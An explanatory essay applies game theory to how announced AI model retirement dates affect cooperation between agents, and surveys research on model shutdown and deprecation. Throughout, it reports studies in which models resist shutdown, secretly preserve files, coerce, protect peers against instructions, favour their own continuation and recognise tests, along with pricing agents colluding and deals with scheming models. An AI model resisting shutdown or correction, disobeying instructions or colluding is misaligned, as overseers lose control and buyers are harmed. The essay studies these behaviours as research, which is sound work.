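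Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. It retired on January 5, 2026, but paying users of the Claude app can still talk to it and developers can request access through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its interview, Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with its retirement and wanted to keep sharing its thoughts. Anthropic suggested a blog and promised to post an essay by the model each week for at least three months, reviewing the essays but not editing them.

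Opus 3 continued to operate after its retirement on January 5, so it would have been wrong to treat that date as its last possible day. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, so this case is reason to give their continued operation some chance, but not enough to expect it. Whether promises that take effect after retirement can influence a model beforehand is a separate question.

The interviews are weak evidence of what models want. Anthropic concedes that the setting and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers. *Model Welfare*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes more negative views. Seven Claude models rated their feelings about 18 aspects of their situation, and deprecation was among the lowest rated. But Mythos Preview considered deprecation acceptable if Anthropic archived the weights.

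### Retraining after the 2025 test

Anthropic also changed how it trains its models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the coercion test every time, while Opus 4 failed one version of it 96% of the time.

Anthropic concluded that the behavior came mainly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that later safety training had failed to correct it. That later training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with tools.

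Training a model on examples of good behavior in scenarios similar to the test reduced its rate of misconduct surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data by using conversations in which the model advises someone facing an ethical dilemma. Because those conversations don't resemble the test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

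A model with a perfect score may still pose some risk, because it may have recognized the test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of coercion rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal signals that represent being tested. In their own simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro once responded to a shutdown order by secretly preserving its files, despite an instruction to comply. They were searching for bad behavior, so this single case can't show how common it is.

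### Newer tests of replacement and shutdown

A subtler way to look for resistance is to ask a model for advice about its own replacement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to make the same 1,000 decisions about whether to upgrade an AI system, once in the role of the old system and once as the new one. The new system's average score was always higher, by up to 5 percentage points.

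Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the new one. An impartial model would make the same recommendation in both roles. Thirteen of the 23 models switched recommendations this way in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When playing the old system, models often cited risks and switching costs that the prompt hadn't mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when playing the new one.

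The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 points better. It was weaker in models that reasoned for longer and in models whose successor was described to them as a continuation of themselves. If such descriptions have the same effect in real retirements, the wording of a developer's notice could matter as well as the retirement date.

A model that answered at random would score 25%. A high rate doesn't prove that a model is trying to survive, because a model that argues for whichever side it is assigned would also score high.

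Other researchers have tested whether models stop when told to. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even after an explicit instruction not to. The results depended heavily on the wording and position of the instruction, and critics of an earlier version of the paper suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the models.

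A model may also not know who sent a stop order. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this source of confusion in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and let each model check whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the failure rate was 0.8% in one set of coding tasks, 3.6% in a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not exceed 0.3% in any of the three. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

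In the command-line tasks, Fable 5 kept working after 23% of the stop requests when it couldn't check signatures, and after none when it could. When Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake stop requests in files and other data that the models read while working, Fable 5 stopped for one and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 26. A model that finds a retirement notice in a document must also decide whether to believe it.

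In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the stop request was genuine, and the models' explanations often gave the task priority. Low failure rates on stop requests don't show how a model would respond to retirement, which ends all of its work rather than a single task.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a partner is about to be shut down. Every model they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect itself or another model. Models resisted a partner's shutdown more when the two had worked together well. Past cooperation therefore affected behavior as a partner's shutdown approached, although here too the models were trying to prevent the shutdown.

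*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated both the behavior and the effect of a good working relationship, using five of the same models. It also found no significant difference between how much the models protected an AI agent facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal.

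## What an announced retirement date does to cooperation

A published retirement date looks like the known last round of a repeated game. If it works like one, two agents that deal with each other every day should stop cooperating as soon as they learn the date, even if it is months away. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving agents their own retirement date in a repeated game. Predictions about retirement dates therefore come from theory, and only some of the steps behind them have experimental evidence.

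The closest experiment is *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Language-model agents move around a grid looking for food, and can give each other energy or steal it. Each agent has a fixed lifespan, and its prompt shows at every step how much remains. But the agents have no fixed partners or payoffs, and they can leave offspring and written notes behind. So their behavior near the end of their lives can't show whether a known end date makes cooperation break down.

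### When the notice acts as the end

Suppose two agents check each other's work once a day, with the standard payoffs. At first, neither knows when a developer will retire one of them. After each day, the developer gives public notice with probability *h*, and exactly *D* more days then remain.

Once the retirement date is announced, the agents are in a finitely repeated game of *D* rounds. By backward induction, both defect on every remaining day. Each earns *D* points during the notice period, 2*D* fewer than the 3*D* each would have earned if both had cooperated.

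Before the notice, the agents can still use trigger strategies. An agent that defects gains 2 points at once and loses 2 on each later day before the notice. It loses nothing during the notice period, because both agents were going to defect then anyway. The average number of later days before the notice is (1 − *h*)/*h*, and cooperation can hold if this is at least 1, that is, if *h* is at most 1/2. This is the usual threshold for a game with a random end, with the notice in place of the end, and it does not depend on the length of the notice period.

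Suppose that notice comes after 364 days on average. These are the totals an agent can expect against a trigger strategy:

| | 60 days' notice | 183 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until the notice** | 1,152 | 1,275 |
| **Defect from the first day** | 428 | 551 |

Cooperation is worth 724 points more in both columns. With daily dealings, *h* is less than 0.3%, so the threshold is easy to meet. Agents would be more likely than not to see a notice before their next meeting only if their meetings were more than about eight months apart.

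Actual models may react to much smaller risks of a match ending. In the tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, cooperation was well worth maintaining whether a match had a 10% or a 25% chance of ending after each round. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash was less forgiving at 25%. After cooperating with a partner that defected, it cooperated again in the next round 1.7% of the time, compared with 3.4% at 10%. OpenAI's model was more forgiving at 25% than at 10%.

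If agents are promised at least 60 days' notice of retirement, they know before notice is given that they have at least 60 more days together. This guarantee does not help them cooperate in this game, because they expect to defect on all of those days. A known earliest retirement date without notice does help, because the agents can still reward and punish each other until that date.

### Five ways to end the same partnership

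Claude Opus 4.5 ran for 364 days before Anthropic gave notice, and the notice left it 60 more. If two agents had dealt with each other once on each of those 424 days, their totals would have depended on what they knew about the end:

| What both agents know | Days of cooperation | Points each |
|---|---|---|
| **The exact date, from launch** | 0 | 424 |
| **A latest possible date, from launch** | 0 | 424 |
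| **The exact date, 183 days ahead** | 241 | 906 |
| **The exact date, 60 days ahead** | 364 | 1,152 |
| **An earliest date only, or nothing** | 424 | 1,272 |

The last row assumes that the agents know of no latest date and always think further days are likely enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Compared with that row, each agent loses 120 points (9% of the total) with 60 days' notice, 366 points (29%) with six months' notice, and two-thirds of the total with a date fixed at launch. In theory, a promise to retire the model "by" a certain day harms cooperation as much as naming the exact day, even if retirement will probably come sooner.

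These comparisons hold the retirement date constant. If a developer would otherwise have switched the model off on the day of the notice, the notice period adds 60 days of service. Each agent then earns only 1 point a day but still ends up 60 points ahead.

The figures for 60 and 183 days also depend on the assumption that nobody could be sure when the notice would come, although the timing of Anthropic's recent notices has been fairly easy to guess. If both agents knew the day of the notice for certain, that day would act as a known end, and cooperation would unravel from it back to the launch.

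Agents can keep cooperating even when they have a good guess about when notice will come. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it comes tonight and, if it doesn't, a 1% chance every night after that. The agents then have a 10% chance of an average of 100 more days before the notice, or 10 expected days, and the threshold requires only one. If the chance on later nights stays at 1%, cooperation fails today only if the agents are more than 99% sure that the notice will come tonight.

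### Why the loss may be smaller

The full loss of 2*D* points requires each agent to be certain that the other is selfish. If A thinks B might be a commitment type that plays the trigger strategy, A can test B by continuing to cooperate after the notice, as in the reputation models. A can expect to gain from the test if the chance that B is a trigger type is above 1/(2*D* − 1). This threshold is 1 in 119 for 60 days' notice and 1 in 365 for 183 days' notice, so a longer notice makes cooperation easier to start.

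Reputation also limits the damage, because Kreps and colleagues' upper bound on defections doesn't grow with the length of the notice. If selfish agents stop cooperating only in the last ten days, each loses about 20 points, whether the notice is 60 days or six months. But the bound can be large. With a 10% chance of a tit-for-tat player, the theorem guarantees imitation of tit-for-tat only for the first 121 days of a six-month notice, and not at all during a 60-day notice.

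A long record of cooperation before the retirement date is announced does little to make a partner doubt that an agent is selfish. Selfish agents would also have cooperated then because it was in their interest, so a partner cannot use the record to tell them from commitment types. Behavior in a known last round is much better evidence, and a partner may be able to look it up for AI models.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against programs that followed either a generous or an exploitative strategy. Each program had a stated reputation and a face that reacted to every result. In the last round against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the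 partner had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more often when the partner's expressions were friendly.

If all agents behaved like GPT-5.2 and defected only on the last day, each would lose 2 points, however long the notice was. If they all behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.6, they would lose nothing. In both cases, agents who defected before the notice would still risk losing the gains from cooperation after it, so they could also cooperate before the notice when *h* was above 1/2.

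However, De Melo and colleagues warn that someone who knows these results and which model an agent runs on could time a defection to exploit it. A selfish partner gains 2 points by defecting on the last day against an agent that will cooperate to the end. If the agent will defect on the last day, the partner does best to defect the day before, which is how unraveling starts. The programs in this experiment followed fixed strategies, so neither response could occur. Affonso argues that in deployment, cooperation is robust to endgame exploitation only in models that seem to value it for its own sake.

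Some models barely react when told that a round is the last. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of small open models the same record of past play and changed only the prompt's information about the future. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated 61% of the time when the prompt announced a final round and 64% when it gave a 99% chance of another. In a shared-resource game, the gap was 15 points. This gap was larger in models with more training after pretraining, rising from 6 points in the untuned versions to 25 in the fully trained ones. The same notice may therefore have very different effects in different kinds of work, even when an agent has certainly read it.

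An experimenter could separate these possibilities by varying the notice period. If cooperation unravels completely, it should stop on the day of the notice. If reputation sustains cooperation, it should last until shortly before retirement, so most of the days added by a longer notice should be cooperative. Models that value cooperation for its own sake shouldn't react to the notice or to the approaching retirement date.

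A second good outcome in the stage game can sustain even more cooperation than reputation can. In the C, D, E game, two agents that receive 60 days' notice can cooperate for 59 days and finish with E, the joint activity that works only if both take part. Each earns 239 points out of a possible 240, compared with 60 if both play D throughout. Two agents might be in this position if their last task were to agree on a single format for their shared records. But if they can talk and always forgive each other on the last day, they play E every day and earn 180 points each.

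### The partner that stays

Usually only one of the two agents is about to retire. If A is leaving, B may have years of work ahead, but it can't gain anything from A after A's last day, so B's incentive to cooperate ends on the same date as A's.

This changes if B also works with other agents that can see how it treats A. Suppose they stop cooperating with B if it defects on a partner that hasn't defected first. A can then rely on B to return its favors until the end, so A's best plan is to cooperate for the first 59 days of a 60-day notice and defect on the last.

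| Over 60 days | A, retiring | B, staying |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody is watching** | 60 | 60 |
| **Others are watching B** | 182 | 177 |
| **Both cooperate throughout** | 180 | 180 |

Together, the agents lose 1 point instead of 240. A defects on the last day, but B still earns nearly three times what it would without an audience. B could gain at most 3 points by breaking the rule, if it defected on the next-to-last day. If even one watching partner then stopped cooperating, B would lose 2 points a day, so the loss would outweigh the gain if B had at least two more days with that partner.

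The watchers must hold B to the rule even on A's last day. If they excused B for defecting that day, on the reasonable ground that A was going to defect too, A would expect to get 1 point that day whatever it did earlier. A would then defect the day before, B would need to be excused for that day too, and cooperation would unravel again.

### Whose last day is it?

All of this assumes that the player in the game ceases to exist on the retirement date, or at least stops caring about what happens afterward. For an AI agent there are several candidates, and retirement doesn't end all of them:

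| Possible player | On the retirement date |
|---|---|
| **One running instance** | Ends, unless it has ended already |
| **The model** | Stops answering, though the developer may keep its weights |
| **The operator** | Continues, usually with another model |
| **The developer** | Continues |

An instance of an AI agent often lasts for only one conversation. If instances are the players, each one already faces a last round when its conversation ends, so the retirement date makes no difference. Its cooperation must then come from something other than its own future, such as an instruction or a habit from training. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that repeated interaction may support less cooperation if agents do not care about the reputation of their future continuations.

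If the operators are the players, the game continues past the retirement date. Two companies whose agents check each other's work will probably still want that work checked the day after one of them changes models. The other company has a reason to keep cooperating if it expects the new agent to honor the arrangement. But an operator's incentives affect its agent's behavior only if the operator's instructions reach the agent and the agent follows them. The developer may care about its models' general reputation, but it has no stake in most of their individual dealings.

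The prediction of unraveling therefore fits best when a single agent keeps its memory from day to day, depends on one model, and pursues goals that it can't advance after that model is retired. An agent on a long task might meet all these conditions, but many customer-service agents would not, because their instructions come from a company that will still be operating after the retirement.

Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, argues that an end an operator can reset, undo or get around by copying the system is a different kind of end from a human death. The notice-period game can be used to measure the effect of this difference on cooperation. Suppose that on the last announced day the developer has a probability *r* of cancelling the retirement, after which normal service resumes with the same chance *h* of a new notice each day. An agent that defects on that day gains 2 points but, if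 the retirement is cancelled, loses 2 points a day for an average of 1/*h* days. Cooperation can therefore survive the last day if *r* is at least *h*.

With an average of 364 days before each notice, a 0.3% chance of a reprieve is enough to support cooperation. It can also support cooperation throughout the notice period if both agents believe in it and would recognize each other afterward. Reprieves do happen, as when OpenAI returned GPT-4o to ChatGPT.

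Liu also tested whether models understand a known end or only recognize a familiar game. A language model defected heavily near the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The effect disappeared when Liu removed the game's name and gave the actions neutral labels. This suggests that a retirement notice in ordinary work might not bring out the behavior that models show in textbook games. But the test had only three repetitions, and the result doesn't hold for every model. In a study by de Melo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 defected in the last round even though the prompts presented the game as a choice between a green project and a blue one.

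### Continuations, forks and strangers

Perrault and Wilder tested directly whom models treat as themselves. They told each model that it was an instance on a platform where every instance pays 10 credits a round for computing. An instance whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently and loses its context, the text it has been working with. The model then chose between two packages of work that paid different amounts to it and to another instance.

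One prompt called the other instance the model's "own continuation" and another called it a "fork", but both described it as having the same weights and context, including the present choice. Any difference in how a model treated the two could therefore only have come from the wording. Other prompts described instances with different histories or weights, with similar goals or abilities, or with a habit of spending spare credits on video games.

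OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and credits for other models less. But in one choice that put its own survival at stake, it could earn 1 credit and stay running, or earn nothing and shut down while the other instance received 10,000 credits. It usually accepted shutdown for a continuation, but almost never for a fork or any other instance.

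Sol was also willing to let a continuation shut down to gain 100 credits for itself. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol acted as if only the sum of the two balances mattered, so either instance could end if the total went up. A model with that attitude need not treat its own retirement date as the end of the game. But the same model does act as if that date were the end when the prompt calls the other instance a fork.

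GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol, though it put some value on keeping every kind of partner running. Claude Fable 5.1 distinguished far less between partners. It valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own, accepted its own shutdown for a partner's benefit, and refused offers that would shut a partner down. The main exception was the model that played video games, which it was more willing to see shut down.

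In Perrault and Wilder's basic version, the other instance never learned what the model had chosen. They then tested a public version, in which future partners could see every model's choices. This is close to the position of an agent whose partner is about to retire, because any future reward can come only from others who see its choices. In the public version, Sol and GLM became more generous with credits and gave up more of the tasks they preferred. Sol became no more willing to accept its own shutdown, and no less willing to allow a partner's. Fable's choices hardly changed, which suggests that its generosity didn't depend on a reward.

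A public record could therefore help keep a surviving partner cooperative if that partner runs on a model like Sol or GLM, though a model like Fable may not need one. A single paragraph of instructions had a larger effect than publicity. When the prompt described the exercise as part of training, with each model's reward equal to its average credits over many runs, Sol and GLM became much less cooperative, and Fable began to favor its own continuation and fork above other partners.

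Perrault and Wilder warn that results from such a simplified setting may not predict behavior elsewhere, because current models' behavior changes readily with the framing. The models may also have recognized the exercise as a test. Of the responses Perrault and Wilder checked in the basic version, 19% of GLM's and 4% of Fable's mentioned a test or simulation, and they regard these figures as minimums. Each model also made a single choice in the first round, so the experiment shows whom a model favors, but not how it would behave over 60 days with a known end.

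### What customers and buyers gain

This is not a good reason to keep retirements secret, because the people who use a model need time to test a replacement, and an agent whose partner is retired without warning may be left with unfinished work. In the basic game, each side loses the equivalent of 40 days of full cooperation with 60 days' notice, and 122 days with six months' notice. If a sudden retirement would harm a customer more than that, notice is worth giving even if cooperation unravels completely. If reputation or an audience keeps cooperation going, each side loses only a few points when notice is given.

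The loss of cooperation can also be good. Suppose the two agents set prices for competing sellers, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high. When cooperation breaks down, the agents lose points because prices fall, which benefits buyers. Longer notice gives buyers more days of competition.

Sellers of goods such as airline tickets, which must be sold by a certain date, already face a known end date. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) examines this kind of market. Colluding sellers normally keep prices up by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them, but the threat weakens as the date approaches. Pricing algorithms can still learn to collude in these markets.

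A retirement date that affects only one seller might be enough to bring prices down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a language-model agent that valued future profits highly competed with one that valued only present profits. The patient agent settled on $1.65, well below the $1.80 the two could have charged by colluding. Its stated reason was to avoid a price war with a rival charging about $1.60. An agent close to retirement resembles the impatient agent, although the experiment varied how much the agents valued the future and gave neither an end date.

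Collusion may also be harder to stop than the theory implies. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found that language-model agents often kept colluding after the reward for it had ended. The seller also usually stays in business after its pricing agent is retired. If the company wants high prices and tells each new agent to maintain them, rivals have little reason to start competing when any one model is retired.

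## Incentives that outlast retirement

An organization usually outlasts the agents that work for it. Human organizations depend on this. All their members leave eventually, often on a date everyone knows, yet colleagues usually keep helping someone who is about to retire.

### Careers that overlap

Economists study incentives that outlast retirement with overlapping-generations games, in which each player takes part for a limited number of rounds and the players retire at different times. Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, give the example of an organization with a fixed retirement age. In such an organization, anyone close to retirement works with someone who will stay. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people with finite careers cooperate more because they belong to an organization with no end.

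Suppose each player plays only two rounds, first with an older partner and then with a newcomer, with the standard payoffs. The older player is in its last round, so it defects whatever happens. Under the organization's rule, the newcomer should cooperate anyway, unless its partner broke this rule as a newcomer.

A newcomer who follows the rule gets 0 points in its first round. In its second round, it gets 5 points by defecting while the next newcomer cooperates. A newcomer who refuses gets 1 point in its first round, but the next newcomer then defects on it, so it gets only 1 point in its second round.

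The threat works only if the next newcomer is willing to carry it out:

| What the newcomer does | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates, as the rule requires** | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Refuses without cause** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Punishes a partner who broke the rule** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Spares a partner who broke the rule** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A newcomer would get 6 points for punishing a rule-breaker and only 5 for sparing it, even if nobody objected when the newcomer spared it.

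The two players together earn 5 points a round instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated, because the older player has no incentive to cooperate in its last round. A newcomer gives up 1 point now to gain 4 later, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the later round has at least a one-in-four chance of taking place. Cremer found a similar pattern in careers, where it can be best to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks.

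The lost point matters less in longer careers. Suppose each player spends 30 rounds with an older partner and then 30 with a newer one. Both cooperate in every round except the older player's last, when the older one defects and the newer one still cooperates. In *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games*, Morooka (2022) calls this kind of benefit before retirement a "terminal bonus". An older player who defected one round early would gain 2 points but lose 4, because it would get 1 point in its last round instead of 5. Under this plan, each player earns 179 points over 60 rounds, compared with 180 for constant cooperation and 60 for constant defection.

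Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that players can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if their careers and the overlaps between them are long enough. The theorem has no conditions on the stage game, so it covers the prisoner's dilemma, unlike Benoit and Krishna's theorem for games with a known end. It also needs no condition on the range of payoffs, because punishers can be rewarded after the cheater has retired and can't share the reward.

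Related results appear in Salant (1991), *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players*, and Smith (1992), *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*. As Kim and Morooka explain, Kandori assumed that players value later points as much as earlier ones, while Smith let them value later points somewhat less.

These results require a line of players with no known end. If everyone knew which newcomer would be the last, that newcomer would have nobody to reward it, and cooperation would unravel.

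People rarely discover such an arrangement on their own. In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) had students at Tilburg University play in sequences, each making one choice after seeing all the earlier ones. A student who cooperated earned 50 guilders if the next student cooperated and 15 if not, while one who defected earned 70 or 30, respectively. After each choice, there was a 90% chance that another student would follow. Students cooperated in only 5 of 31 choices, although cooperation by everyone was an equilibrium.

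In other sessions, students who received a recommendation to cooperate only if everyone before them had done so cooperated in 11 of 30 choices. Offerman and colleagues also had students write down complete strategies, and 16 of the 38 in these sessions always defected. When the experimenters simulated long sequences of these strategies, cooperation fell from 37% to 7%, because after a single defection, no one who followed the recommendation cooperated again.

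*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared organizations that replaced one of their two members at a time with organizations that replaced both at once. When memberships overlapped, newcomers responded to the organization's history, but this did not raise cooperation much. The theorems show that overlapping careers can support cooperation, but these experiments give little reason to expect that overlap alone will produce it.

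### What successive AI models would need

Developers retire models at different times, so a company that runs one agent on an older model and another on a newer one has agents with overlapping careers. The newer agent could help the older one until the older one is retired, and expect the same help from its own successor.

For this to work, each new agent must be able to see what its partner did and why. If it sees only whether its partner cooperated as a newcomer, it can't tell a selfish refusal from a justified punishment and has to treat both alike. If new agents defect in both cases, a newcomer who meets a rule-breaker gets 1 + 1 = 2 points by punishing it and 0 + 5 = 5 by sparing it. Newcomers therefore don't punish rule-breakers, and agents have no reason to follow the rule.

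Bhaskar (1998) studied this problem in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, using a model in which each generation can make a transfer to the one before. If players' knowledge of the past is mildly limited, no transfers occur in any equilibrium where they don't randomize. Transfers can occur in equilibria where players randomize, but those equilibria break down if payoffs vary slightly at random. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, also found that cooperation fails in some classes of games if newcomers see only recent history. AI agents could share a complete log more easily than people can, but the log helps only if each new agent reads and trusts it.

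Successors also have to honor the record. A retiring model can't control how a developer trains the next one, and Affonso found large changes in cooperation between generations. An operator could reduce this risk by instructing every new agent to follow the same rule.

The agent must also value a reward that comes late in its service. An instance that lasts for one conversation would have to care about a later instance of the same model. Some models seem to do this when a prompt describes the later instance as their continuation.

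### A name that stays in business

An organization's reputation can also outlast everyone who works for it. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, used this idea to explain what a firm is. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, describes the firm in Kreps's theory as an intangible name. A series of short-lived decision-makers act under that name, and each has a stake in keeping its reputation good.

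*Kreps (1990)* (2016), a course wiki's summary, gives the payoffs for a game in which a buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If the buyer doesn't, both get 0. If the buyer does and the seller honors that trust, each gets 1. If the seller abuses it, the seller gets 2 and the buyer loses 1. A seller in business for only one round will abuse any trust, so the buyer offers none.

Now suppose a seller can buy a trusted name for *p* points at the start of the round and sell it for the same price at the end. Buyers trust the name until a seller abuses that trust, after which the name is worthless. A seller who honors trust ends with −*p* + 1 + *p* = 1 point, and one who abuses it ends with 2 − *p*. Honoring trust is therefore better if the name costs more than 1 point, even though each seller leaves after a single round.

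The name has value only because people expect others to value it. There is also an equilibrium in which no buyer ever trusts a seller. The arrangement would also collapse if it had a known last owner, because that owner could not resell the name.

*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* shows that owners near retirement can have as much reason to work hard as young ones if they can sell their firm's reputation. But this market can collapse if the public learns when a firm changes owners. In *Something to Prove*, Bar-Isaac (2004) describes a career in which people first work to build their own reputation, then work in old age to build their firm's because they hope to sell it to their juniors.

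An AI model can't sell a name, so this incentive applies to the company that operates it. If that company's partners would hold one agent's defection against the next agent, the company is in the same position as Kreps's firm and has a reason to instruct a retiring agent to cooperate through its last day.

A developer's reputation can also outlast a model if people judge agents by who made their models, and the developer can influence many operators' agents at once through training. Whether the reputation belongs to the operator or the developer, partners need some reason to believe that the next model will behave like the last. A public retirement notice may make them doubt this, much as news of a sale can make customers doubt a firm.

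Escaping a bad reputation must also carry a penalty. With the standard payoffs, an agent that could return every day under a new name and still find a trusting partner would earn 5 points a day by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. To deter this, the penalty for taking a new name must exceed 2 points. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives a similar condition for sellers, who might meet it by paying for advertising or by charging low prices at first. New accounts for software agents can be very cheap, so partners may have to withhold full trust until an agent has earned it.

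### A payment after the last round

A payment for good conduct can have the same effect as a reputation if it arrives after the last round. Suppose two agents have 60 days' notice, and each will receive *R* points afterward unless it is the first to defect. If both first defect on the same day, both lose the payment. An agent that defects only in response to an earlier defection keeps the payment.

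On the last day, an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and loses *R*, so a payment of at least 2 points is enough to deter it. On any earlier day, a defector also loses 2 points on each remaining day because its partner stops cooperating. The same payment therefore supports cooperation on all 60 days.

If the payment is more than 2 points, backward induction itself leads to cooperation. For example, suppose the payment is 3 points and neither agent has ever defected. If its partner cooperates on the last day, an agent gets 3 + 3 = 6 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If its partner defects, it gets 0 + 3 = 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Both agents therefore cooperate on the last day.

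On the day before, cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 + 6 = 9 points over the two days, and defecting earns 5 + 1 = 6. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 and defecting earns 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating also earns more on every earlier day, whatever the other agent does, so cooperation throughout is the only subgame-perfect outcome.

A payment only for cooperating on the last day would not prevent earlier defection. Both agents would cooperate on that day whatever had happened before, so they would defect on the other 59, as in the ordinary game.

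| Payment of 3 points | Days of cooperation | Points each, without the payment | Points each, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None offered** | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **For cooperating on the last day** | 1 | 62 | 65 |
| **For never defecting first** | 60 | 180 | 183 |

Employers have long used delayed pay in a similar way. The economist Edward Lazear argued that firms may prefer pay that rises steeply with age, even if productivity doesn't, because of the incentives it creates. He also warned against treating a pension as only a savings account. Another course summary, *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), describes a scheme in which a government sets an official's wages over two periods to deter bribe-taking.

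The payment must be larger if defections can go unnoticed or the agent doubts that it will be paid. Suppose the payer would detect a last-day defection with probability *d*, and the agent thinks an honest claim will be paid with probability *t*. Defecting gains the agent 2 points but lowers its expected payment by *d* × *t* × *R*, so *R* must be at least 2/(*dt*). If half of defections go unnoticed and the agent thinks an honest claim has a 10% chance of being paid, the minimum rises from 2 points to 40. If the payer would also wrongly accuse a cooperative agent 10% of the time, the minimum rises to 50.

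### Deals with AI systems

Proposals to pay AI systems mainly concern schemers, which are models that behave well while secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, because an operator doesn't need to pay an agent that reliably follows instructions. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that a deal is most promising with a model so weak that it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a model has a reason to accept an offer because it can expect to be replaced by more capable successors that may not share its goals.

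In a deal with an AI model, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model might reveal its own misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. The model could have the money spent on a cause it favored, on computing power to think through its values, or on running copies of itself later. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people could judge whether the model had kept its side.

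This is a deferred reward, and the model has good reason to doubt that it will arrive. By the time the reward is due, the developer already has what it wanted and the model may have been retired. In Kreps's trust game, the model is the buyer and the developer is the seller. The developer gets 1 point for keeping its promise and 2 for breaking it.

The developer has more to lose by breaking a promise if later models can see its record and refuse to deal with it afterward. It then does better to keep its promises if the chance of another deal is always at least 1/2. A record of kept promises therefore matters most if models learn about it, for example from their training data, and if the developer expects to need more deals. Redwood Research recommends building such a record with deals that pay out immediately.

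Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. Preserved weights make it possible to reward a retired model by running it again, and they let researchers examine it later with better tools. But the promise to preserve weights does not commit Anthropic to running a retired model or honoring a deal with it.

Critics doubt that models have stable wants that a payment could satisfy. It is also unclear whether a deal with one instance or persona would bind the others. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research replies that a model only has to act as if it can make deals. Whether it has inner experiences doesn't matter if an offer changes its behavior.

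The evidence only partly supports this reply. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would lie less if it could object to tasks it disliked. In some cases, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to take its objection to Fish.

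A reward after retirement also requires more consistency than a single choice does, because the reward has to motivate the model, and the model has to remember the agreement, in every conversation until its last. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the agreement to later prompts or training the model on documents about it. Either might carry the agreement across conversations, but the model's preferences could still change.

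Checking whether a model has kept its side of a deal is also difficult, because nobody can easily confirm that it has stopped all secret sabotage. Redwood Research proposes paying for some things that people can check immediately, such as the disclosure of a security flaw, and judging the rest later with better tools. Waiting should make the judgment more accurate, but it leaves the model uncertain for longer about whether it will be paid.

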